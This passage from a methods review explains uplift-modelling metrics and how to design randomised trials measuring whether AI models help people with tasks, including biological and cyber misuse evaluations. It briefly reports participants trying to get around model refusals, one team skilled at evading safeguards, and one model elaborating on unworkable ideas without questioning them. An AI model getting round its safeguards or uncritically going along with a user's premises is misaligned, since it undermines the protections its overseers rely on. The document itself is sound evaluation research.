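Li's benchmark, *UpliftBench*, tests whether different measures rank the same method first. (Singh's paper uses the same name for an unrelated comparison.) Li ran 12 methods on 25 datasets from seven sources, four of them marketing trials.

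| Trial | Customers used | Best method by Qini | Lead larger than noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillstrom | 64,000 | One model with treatment as an input | No |
| Lenta | 10,000 of 687,000 | Class transformation | Yes |
| MegaFon | 10,000 of 600,000 | S-learner and X-learner, tied | No |
| X5 | 10,000 of 200,000 | None clearly above zero | No |

Whenever a method leads, it is a simple one. This may be due more to the sample sizes than to the methods, since the R-learner and DR-learner need good estimates of several quantities, and a few of their runs did not finish in the time allowed. Li's extra test on Criteo supports this explanation. With 10,000 records, each test set contained only about 19 visits by control customers. When Li raised the sample to 100,000, the ranking of the six main learners was unrelated to the earlier one (a rank correlation of −0.03), and the X-learner moved from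 last to second. Class transformation led at both sizes, but its lead was always within the noise.

The measures disagreed in two places. One was IHDP, a standard test set that combines real data on infants with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. Over 100 versions of it, Li took pairs of models and checked whether the one with the better Qini score also estimated the effects more accurately. It did in 52% of cases, barely better than chance, compared with 73% for the AUUC. Li tested whether extreme outcomes, unequal groups or noise explained the failure, and none did. On two other collections with numerical outcomes and known effects, the Qini score tracked accuracy about as well as the AUUC. So the Qini score can be useful for outcomes such as spending, but an analyst can't tell in advance when it will fail. Li advises computing both scores and distrusting whichever model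 wins when they disagree.

The other disagreement concerned decisions about whom to treat. Li used data from a job-training experiment and a rule that trains everyone whose predicted uplift is zero or more. Picking a model by its Qini score or AUUC did no better than picking one at random, while picking by the estimated value of the resulting rule did better than random. When Li replaced the fixed threshold of zero with one chosen from the data, the loss from choosing by Qini shrank by 81%, as one would expect if the models ranked people reasonably well but got the overall level of uplift wrong. The Qini score was a good enough guide for a rule that treats a fixed share of people. The evidence on this point is thin, because the ten job-training datasets are overlapping divisions of one sample.

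*Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* found an even sharper split between accuracy and targeting. The study simulated outcomes for Hillstrom's 64,000 customers and distorted the data in four ways, one of which was to let customers' characteristics influence who was treated. When that bias was strongest and the budget covered 30% of customers, the method with the smallest error in predicted effects was the worst at targeting. The average effect on the customers it chose was 1.58, against 2.71 for those chosen by a neural network with the largest error of the nine models. At that budget, the AUUC's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.95 with the ranking by true targeting results, compared with 0.23 to 0.75 for the Qini score. The paper suggests that the Qini formula's scaling of control responses magnifies errors when a band has few controls. When the budget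 covered only 10% of customers, though, the Qini score ranked the models more accurately than the AUUC at every level of that bias.

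## Designing a trial in which the treatment is access to an AI model

Access to an AI model is harder to control in a trial than a marketing letter, because the developer may change the model partway through and people in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones. AI trials also tend to be small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 human uplift studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Much of the design work goes into choosing which average effect to estimate and keeping bias out of the estimate.

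### Which question the trial answers

In an invented task, 10% of people succeed using only the internet, 20% with last year's model, 35% with a human expert's advice and 30% with a new model. After six months of practice with the new model, 45% would succeed. Only 60% of people who are offered the new model use it.

| Question | Calculation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the new model, compared with the internet alone | 30 − 10 | +20 |
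| Being offered the new model, compared with the internet alone | 0.6 × 20 | +12 |
| Using the new model, compared with last year's | 30 − 20 | +10 |
| Using the new model, compared with asking an expert | 30 − 35 | −5 |
| Using the new model after six months' practice, compared with the internet alone | 45 − 10 | +35 |

All five answers are correct, so researchers need to decide which one they want before they recruit anybody.

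Researchers assign access at random, but people then choose whether to use the model. Comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't gives the *intention-to-treat* effect. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that this effect is usually smaller than the effect per user, because the average includes people who never adopt the tool. An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the intention-to-treat effect. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service agents, estimates it by counting every agent who had access, including those who ignored the AI's suggestions.

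To estimate the effect of using the model, analysts divide the effect of the offer by how much the offer increased use. Comparing users with controls would bring back the selection effect. If 60% of the treatment group and 10% of controls use the model, and the offer raises success by 10 points, the estimated effect of use is 10 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 20 points. This is the *complier average causal effect*, the average effect among people who use the model only if the trial offers it. The calculation assumes that the offer affects results only through use, and that it doesn't discourage anyone from using AI.

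The estimated effect of use also depends on what counts as use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied randomly assigned licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Over 90% of people with access used it at least once, but many did not use it regularly. If an analyst counts everyone who ever used it as a user, the estimated effect of use is close to the effect of being offered a licence. If only 45% were regular users and the analyst counted only them, the estimate would double, because the analyst would also be attributing the occasional users' gains to them.

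Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit the control group to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others give it access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures what Copilot adds to autocomplete.

A trial can measure what AI as a whole adds by giving the control group only the internet, or what a new release adds by giving that group last year's model. The second comparison is useful for a release decision but can hide a trend. If each of five releases adds 5 percentage points to a success rate that starts at 10%, no single increase looks alarming, but the rate reaches 35%. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Paskov and colleagues therefore separate the control condition, which a study uses to estimate its effect, from a baseline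 that researchers use to compare studies over time. A trial could include both comparisons by adding a third group, but it would need to recruit more people.

**Participants' experience with AI.** Safety researchers often want to know how well people could use a model a few years after its release, but a trial measures what its participants can do now. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices might show little uplift at first, but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools.

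Training can narrow the gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Everybody took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment, so the course could not account for a difference between the groups. But four hours is not enough to make someone a practised user, and about 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments.

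### Participants who stand in for someone else

Researchers cannot recruit a random sample of terrorists, so they recruit stand-ins, and a result applies to attackers only to the extent that the two groups have similar knowledge, persistence and motives. Hong and colleagues accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, 157 participants stood in for lower-skilled attackers.

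The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. A student may give up sooner than a committed attacker would, which could make AI look less useful, but may also be better at judging a model's advice, which could have the opposite effect. Cost also limits who takes part. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

People also differ in their skill with AI, and in a small trial chance can put most of the experienced users in one group. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying, which means measuring each person's skill and then randomising separately among people of similar skill. They have to measure skill before assignment, because someone who has spent three weeks with a model may rate their own skill differently. For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also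 recommends randomising in small blocks within each skill level, which keeps the two groups nearly equal in size at every level.

### Tasks, scores and incentives

A trial can cover only a few of the routes to a harmful or useful result. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried that nobody should care about uplift measured in an unrealistic test environment.

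The tasks also need to be the right difficulty. If almost everyone fails even with AI, or almost everyone succeeds without it, the trial has little chance of detecting an effect. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of people with AI to complete their core sequence of tasks, which would give 90% power with about 75 people per group. But only 6.6% of controls completed it. If AI had still multiplied the success rate by the factor they assumed, to about 14%, the trial would have needed roughly 270 people per group for the same power. Larger pilot studies would help, as would scoring the intermediate steps, since people who don't finish can still differ in how far they get.

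Researchers should name one primary outcome in advance. A trial that tests 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups makes 48 comparisons, and two or three of them will typically be significant at the 5% level even if access to the model has no effect.

The scoring can favour AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the computer-based study of 57 novices mentioned earlier, found that responses written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out step by step. A grader who mistakes length for quality would score such responses higher even if they were no better. Physical measurements and questions with fixed answers avoid this problem, but they cover a narrower range of abilities.

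Paying people for good results makes them try harder, as real workers or attackers would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff on hourly pay with no performance bonus, so they had little to gain by secretly using AI, but also less reason to persist with a hard problem. Effort may differ between the groups too, so it helps to log working time. If the AI group scores higher because having a model led its members to work longer, that is still an effect of access, but it is little evidence of the quality of the model's advice.

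### Randomising people, tasks or teams

A trial can assign each person to one condition throughout, or give the same person AI on some tasks and withhold it on others. Zhang and colleagues used both designs, with ten participants without a science background alternating between conditions from task to task and 47 with scientific and programming experience each working in a single condition.

Having each person work both with and without AI removes the differences between people from the comparison. Suppose 20 people each do two tasks, the standard deviation of average ability between people is 15 points, and the standard deviation of one person's scores between tasks is 10 points. If ten people have AI for both tasks and ten have it for neither, the standard error of the effect is 7.4 points. If everyone does one task with AI and one without, it is 3.2 points. The first design would need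 more than five times as many people to match that precision.

The saving depends on the tasks not affecting each other. A participant who learns a technique from the model on Monday can use it without the model on Tuesday, which raises the control score and makes the effect look smaller. Switching therefore suits short, unrelated questions better than a skill that takes weeks to learn. The trial should also randomize which tasks get AI. A fixed alternation is easier to run, but participants can predict their next AI turn, and those who can choose the order of their questions may save the harder ones for it.

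Sometimes neither people nor tasks are the right unit. If colleagues share tips, researchers can assign whole teams, at the cost of precision. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per team and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between teams. With ten people per team and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the trial needs nearly twice as many people.

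### Participants who know which group they are in

There is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, so participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations of it can change how they perform. People with a model may try harder because they think the researchers expect them to do better. Controls may become discouraged, which exaggerates the measured effect, or they may work harder to prove that they don't need AI, which shrinks it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls the controls' two reactions resentful demoralisation and compensatory rivalry. It recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for controls. Participants can still tell which group they are in, but a better-designed interface can't be mistaken for an effect of the model.

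Participants' expectations bias the result if the trial aims to isolate what the model can do. But an employer who buys licences also gets the staff's enthusiasm, at least until the novelty wears off, and may want the trial to include its effect.

The people who score the work don't need to know who had AI. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a coded identity, and the two coordinators who collected the samples knew the assignments but took no part in the assessment. Assessors received samples from both groups in mixed batches, and the statisticians wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group. Written answers are harder to disguise because an AI's style may reveal that it was used, even when graders work from shuffled copies without names.

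### Keeping AI out of the control group

Contamination makes the groups more alike and usually hides part of the effect. In the invented task, 10% succeed with the internet alone and 30% with the model. If a fifth of controls secretly use the model and benefit as much as anyone else, 14% of controls succeed. The measured difference then falls from 20 percentage points to 16, and the model appears to roughly double the success rate instead of tripling it.

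One interviewee expected cheating by control participants to matter more in AI trials than in drug trials, because control patients usually can't get the drug. Even honest participants may see AI output by accident, since search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues told controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries. They logged use of the study's own models but could not rule out AI use elsewhere.

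Hong and colleagues went further by supplying the laptops and phones that participants worked on and using device and network filters to block known AI tools. Controls could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the study also blocked email and messaging. The rules prohibited studying the tasks at home. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls admitted occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. The true number may have been higher, since the surveys relied on participants to report their own use.

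Removing known cheats from the analysis can create a new bias. If the weakest controls are the ones who use AI, removing them makes the control group look stronger than it was. Keeping everyone in the main analysis is safer, with a second result that excludes the cheats reported as a check. The interviewees also suggested an amnesty at the end of the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

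*Spillover* happens when a treated participant shares a model's advice with a control participant, who benefits without opening an AI tool. Blocking software can't prevent this. Researchers can schedule the groups at different times or, as Hong and colleagues did, put them in separate rooms, but these measures make the trial less like ordinary work, where people share advice. As AI spreads into everyday software, an internet without AI also becomes a less realistic condition for the control group.

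### A model that changes during the trial

A developer can update a model without renaming it. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun to refuse many more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. A researcher who doesn't know about such an update may attribute its effects to the participants.

If a model update during the trial reaches the whole treatment group at once, the comparison with controls is still fair, but the result is an average over two versions of the model, as in the earlier case of letters with two different discounts. If only some participants get the update, people in the same group are receiving different treatments, and the researchers may not know who received which.

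*Freezing* the version for the whole trial keeps the treatment constant. But four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A frozen trial of that length would have described outdated models. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they appeared, including GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. They therefore measured the effect of access to that summer's leading models, and most of that access came before GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues also added a model midway and found no significant difference, but only 11% of participants used it, so the check could have detected only a very large difference.

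The treatment also includes the settings around the model. Hong and colleagues used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so their trial measures how much the underlying models can help. The public versions might help less. The practitioners mainly asked developers for fixed, clearly labelled versions and for continued access to old versions under secure conditions.

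### Percentage points or ratios

An increase from 1% to 3% and an increase from 30% to 90% both have a risk ratio of 3.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 20 |
| 30% | 90% | 60 | 3 | 21 | 600 |

The difference between the two groups' success rates shows directly how many more people would succeed with the model. The ratio of the rates is more useful when the trial's tasks are easier than the real tasks. If real attackers succeed a tenth as often as the trial's control group did, the difference in percentage points may not carry over, because it could be larger than any improvement they could achieve. The ratio might carry over, but this isn't guaranteed.

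The starting rate limits how large a ratio can be. If 40% of people succeed at a task without AI, the risk ratio can't exceed 2.5. Ratios are also very unstable when successes are rare. If 3 of 100 people succeed with AI and 1 of 100 without it, the risk ratio is 3, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 28. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio has no finite value.

Readers also need to check which ratio a study reports. The fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report is an odds ratio (4.16), which compares successes per failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio is about 3.4. The two ratios are close when success is rare and move further apart as it becomes more common, as the table shows. Under CONSORT (2025), the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, a trial with a yes-or-no outcome should report both absolute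 and relative effects. If a study gives the success rate in each group, readers can calculate both.

### Nine challenges and 33 guidelines

Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025. Fifteen of the 16 studies were randomised trials, six focused mainly on biology, and three were not expected to be published. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. The researchers grouped the practitioners' difficulties into nine challenges and judged how specific each was to language models.

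| Challenge | How new it is | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to the outcome | Familiar, made worse | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choosing a control condition | Known, but the usual fixes fall short | Agreed conventions for controls and baselines |
| Recruiting the right people | Familiar, made worse | Natural experiments during gradual product launches |
| Skill with AI varies and keeps changing | Known, but the usual fixes fall short | Measuring skill, training people, stratifying |
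| The model changes during the study | Peculiar to language models | Fixed versions and stored copies |
| Contamination and spillover | Known, but the usual fixes fall short | Blocking, monitoring, separation, amnesties |
| Expectancy effects | Known, but the usual fixes fall short | Blinded assessors, later statistical checks |
| Missing documentation | Familiar, made worse | Restricted access to sensitive details |
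| Applying results to other models and later years | Familiar, made worse | Fixed baselines, shared tasks, natural experiments |

Only silent changes to the model got the highest rating. Even this problem is partly a difference of degree, since any trial of online software faces updates, but a language model's behaviour can change in ways that a list of features would not show. The practitioners also suggested testing a trial's procedures on AI agents before paying human participants. This could expose a badly designed task cheaply, but it can't show how people will behave. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so the list may miss problems that arise mainly in developers' own trials.

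*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives researchers 33 guidelines for handling many of the same problems. It recommends reporting the effect of offering access as the main result and the effect of use as a check. In misuse studies, the effect of use arguably deserves more weight, since a determined attacker will use the model. The guidelines also call for researchers to write down beforehand how AI is supposed to help and how it might fail to, and to look for harms such as over-reliance and loss of skill. Several guidelines cover statistical inference, which Paskov and colleagues left out of their classification because the practitioners had other concerns.

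The most demanding of these sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. It also advises planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. A trial that follows both recommendations needs about 330 to 590 participants for 80% power, three to five times the median in the interview study. With 110 participants, a trial would detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations about 55% of the time at the usual threshold and about 24% at the stricter one.

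The strict threshold guards against false claims that AI helps. In a study of dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and the threshold makes that mistake more likely. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by following the guidelines' advice to treat p-values as degrees of evidence and report confidence intervals. If the interval includes a large effect, a safety team can see that the trial has not ruled it out.

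The two papers also differ on openness. The guidelines call for public deposits of data, prompts and materials, while Paskov and colleagues describe restricted access for studies whose details could help an attacker. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research. Their developers decline to offer a lighter version because the guidelines depend on one another, but a small team will still have to choose among them.

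### Separating the model's ability from the user's

A trial measures how well a person and a model perform together. If access to the model makes no difference, the model may be unable to give useful answers, or the participants may have failed to get those answers from it or to recognise them. In the first case the result should hold until a better model is available, while in the second it could change with practice or a better interface to the same model.

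Running the model alone on the same tasks helps to show whether scores were limited by the model or by how people used it. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, in molecular biology, models working alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored 0.253. The novices failed to use much of what the models could do, so the trial probably understates what practised users would achieve. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 0.413 and the average model 0.411, so there is much less sign that the novices got less out of the models than they could have.

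People working with a model can score higher than the model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. The novices could question a model repeatedly and compare several models' answers, though a few had also found some of the exam's questions in full online. The model's own score also depends on how it is tested. A model given one plain prompt may do worse than the same model with search tools and several attempts, so researchers should test it under conditions close to those the participants had.

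No language model can culture cells by itself, so a laboratory trial has no direct equivalent of this score. Researchers can instead ask the model for a written protocol and have experts grade it, or they can read the participants' chat logs. In the logs, Hong and colleagues found that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so more practice writing prompts might not have been enough.

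## Measuring help with harmful tasks done on paper or on a computer

In the first trials of whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, participants wrote plans or answered questions, and specialists graded the results. Paper trials like these cost less than laboratory trials and don't require anyone to handle anything dangerous, but they can only measure how much a model adds to what people know and can plan.

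### Two trials with no significant result

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial of language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with three teams working on each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could spend up to 80 hours on it.

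Four biologists scored the biology in the plans and four security specialists scored the operations, both on a scale from 1 to 9. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that strong operations could not make up for very weak biology. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. A simple average would have given it 2.88.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52 points, compared with 3.64 for plans written with the first model and 2.96 for plans written with the second. Overall, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the teams without one (p = 0.64). No plan reached the 7 points that counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning such an attack.

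The data are too noisy to support such a firm conclusion. Only four teams worked without a model, and teams using the same model differed by as much as 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated from the teams' scores, runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of around 1.4 points, or 40% of the control score, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

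The trial also tested models that often refused to help. Chat logs showed that the first model declined many detailed questions, and most teams using it went back to ordinary searching. RAND added three more teams to see how much prior knowledge mattered. Two of them, with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, came last and third from last despite having a model. The third, made up of people skilled at getting round safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24, which seems to have been mainly because its members read academic papers carefully. Their plan also did not go through the judges' final discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Team membership apparently affected scores more than access to a model did, and with so few teams, that variation could easily hide a modest effect from the model.

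OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had the internet alone and half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks in a session of up to five hours. Graders marked the answers out of ten without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

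The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Because of this difference, we can't conclude from these figures that experts gain more from AI than students do.

Whether the result counts as significant depends on the correction for multiple tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, making 50 comparisons. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, each test needed a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people in each condition, an effect would then have to exceed 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, compared with about 0.7 for a single test. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that total accuracy would have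 been significant if tested alone. Picking that measure after seeing the data would be the kind of search the correction guards against, but most researchers would have named it as the primary measure in advance. The trial is therefore better read as weak evidence of a small gain than as evidence of no gain.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either trial as conclusive. He pointed out that OpenAI's participants got no credit for later steps if they missed an early one, so a person who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that real attackers could work in groups, take longer and learn by trial and error, and that even a tiny effect could matter enormously if the outcome was a pandemic. He added that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would be no evidence that its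 successor was safe. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a third trial from that year, which tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three conditions and also found no significant effect.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) describes a trial whose results differed from those of a year earlier. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

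| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The Sonnet group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the one released. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, and released it with stronger safeguards.

The ratios compare average marks and are not risk ratios. Every participant made critical errors, so all three groups scored zero on the stricter standard of whether a plan would work. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports the same problem in an earlier experiment, where even the best plan written with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

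The ratios are also imprecise because the groups are so small. Assuming nine people per group, the 95% interval for the Opus ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.8 if the ± figures are standard deviations between participants, or from below 1 to above 7 if they are standard errors of the averages.

Measured uplift also depends on the grading rubric. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary of an earlier release, puts that model's uplift in Anthropic's weapons evaluation at about 2.1. The Claude 4 card gives 1.53 for the same model under Deloitte's updated rubric. The gain over control fell by about half, from 110% to 53%, although nobody's ability had changed. Ratios from different trials are therefore comparable only if the graders used the same rubric.

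Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to RAND's null finding and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of it, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had obstructed RAND's teams and used different participants, tasks and graders. The two trials therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the models.

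Few developers had published comparable trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one at Anthropic and none at six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic has since tested more skilled participants. For its Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026, it asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult procedure already described in the scientific literature. They had 16 hours of working time. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

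| Condition | Participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six controls who had only the internet, but the best protocol from the Mythos Preview group still had two critical failures. Opus 4.6 appears to have helped less than Opus 4.5. However, people using Opus 4.5 could spread their hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

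The same card describes what it calls an uplift trial, in which ten biologists used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios. The card mentions no group working without the model, so the trial measures what people could produce with the model's help, not how much the model added. The graders noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise.

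In a 2026 review of Anthropic's risk assessment for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, outside reviewers at MCNAIR urged the company to scale up its human-run evaluations. Larger trials would help most in testing whether one model gives more help than the last, since the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between using a model and using none.

### Ten novices, then 47 more

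The study by Scale AI and SecureBio (Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Its 57 novices worked on about 200 questions and tasks, grouped into eight sets. The ten participants without a science background answered questions on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and general research skills over two months. The other 47 did longer computer tasks, typically one each. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for many questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

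The overall odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and it averages over very different results.

| Task | Time limit | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 1.5 hours each | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human pathogen questions | 1.5 hours each | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| One of three coding tasks | 5 hours | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long virology design task | 13 hours | 0.582 | 0.534 |

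People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, all except the long design task, which was the closest thing in the study to a complete project. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made no difference there because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. If so, much of AI's benefit elsewhere comes from finding the right source. The result is uncertain, though, because only 15 people did the task and the instructions left out a section that the graders' rubric required.

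Participants recorded their best answer every half hour. On most tasks, scores kept rising for people with AI but barely changed for the control group. A test that allows only one quick exchange with a model would miss this improvement.

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The novices scored 0.277 on virology, compared with 0.222 for the experts, and 0.413 on human pathogens, compared with 0.310. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 0.325 against 0.253. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the experts might well have done better with the same time limit.

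Several features of the design weaken the main result, and they do not all push in the same direction.

- **Alternating assignment.** For the ten participants who switched between AI and no AI in a fixed order, skills carried over from AI turns would make the measured effect too small. Choosing which questions to save for those turns could bias it either way.
- **No blinding.** Everyone knew when they had AI, and fixed-answer questions do not protect against uneven effort.
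- **Models added midway.** Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but so few people used it that it can hardly have driven the overall gain.
- **Answers online.** Both conditions allowed web searches, so the exam questions that a few participants found in full could have raised either group's scores. The researchers stopped collecting data on the worst-affected exam early.

None of these seems large enough to account for the overall gain. A more serious limitation is that ten people produced nearly all the answers to the written questions. Some participants were also new to biology but had experience testing language models and writing prompts, so novices without that experience might gain less.

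Participants also judged their own answers poorly. When they were completely confident, people with AI averaged about 0.45 and controls about 0.35. A higher average score is less useful to someone planning to act on the answers if they cannot tell which ones are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated reading of participants' written comments, and people who hit a refusal may not have mentioned it. The same method detected AI refusals in the comments of 22% of control participants, who were not supposed to be using AI, so the 89.6% is best treated as a rough estimate.

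### Why a model can do better without the person

Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 0.605 and novices using them scored 0.422. The gap in molecular biology, mentioned earlier, was even wider. These results contradict one reason OpenAI gave in 2024 for using human participants. It expected a model to provide better information with a person involved, because people can tailor their prompts, correct the model's mistakes and ask follow-up questions.

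One likely cause is that novices did not know when to trust the model. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who checks a correct, expert-level answer against a web page they only half understand may replace it with a wrong one. The researchers did not randomise how much people deferred, so other differences between participants or questions could explain some of the association.

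Part of the gap comes from how researchers make the comparison. They often quote the score of the best model, which they can identify only after marking the answers. The novices had to choose among several models without that knowledge, and they sent only a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular one. A fairer comparison would use a model chosen at random, or a simple rule such as taking the majority answer.

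Assisted novices did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, but the comparison used only 18 questions, so one more wrong answer would have lowered the novices' score by at least five percentage points. Refusals can also lower a model's score. On the long virology task, two of the four models refused most or all prompts, and each refusal counted as zero.

In the Mythos Preview trial, the difference between 4.0 and 4.3 critical failures is too small to mean much with five runs and 12 people. The model's own protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by people using it, so at least some of the biologists improved on what the model could do alone. Their expertise may explain this, since a biologist can recognise a bad suggestion more easily than a novice can.

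The gap matters most for questions with a single correct answer, which a user could copy from the model. In a longer project, the user still has to decide what to ask and notice when the model has made a mistake.

### Help with computer attacks

A cyber trial can come much closer to the real act than a biology trial on paper. Researchers can set up an isolated network and record whether a participant breaks in, whereas the biology trial produces a document that someone has to judge.

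Defence is easier to study openly than attack. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested AI help with 58 participants, 34 looking for phishing messages and 24 for network intrusions. With AI, participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. They relied on the model more in complex cases, and its tone and apparent certainty affected how much they trusted it.

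The defenders' gains cannot be used to estimate an attacker's, because the defenders judged evidence they were given, while an attacker has to find a weakness and exploit it. In RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute, 157 participants representing lower-skilled attackers were meant to do both.

The choice of outcome also matters more in cyber trials, because an attacker can often try many targets with little effort. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 4% with it, and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The expected number of break-ins doubles from two to four, but the chance of at least one rises only from 87% to 98%. A criminal who earns money from each break-in would care about the expected number, while a saboteur who needs only one might care about the chance of getting it.

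### From a plan to an attack

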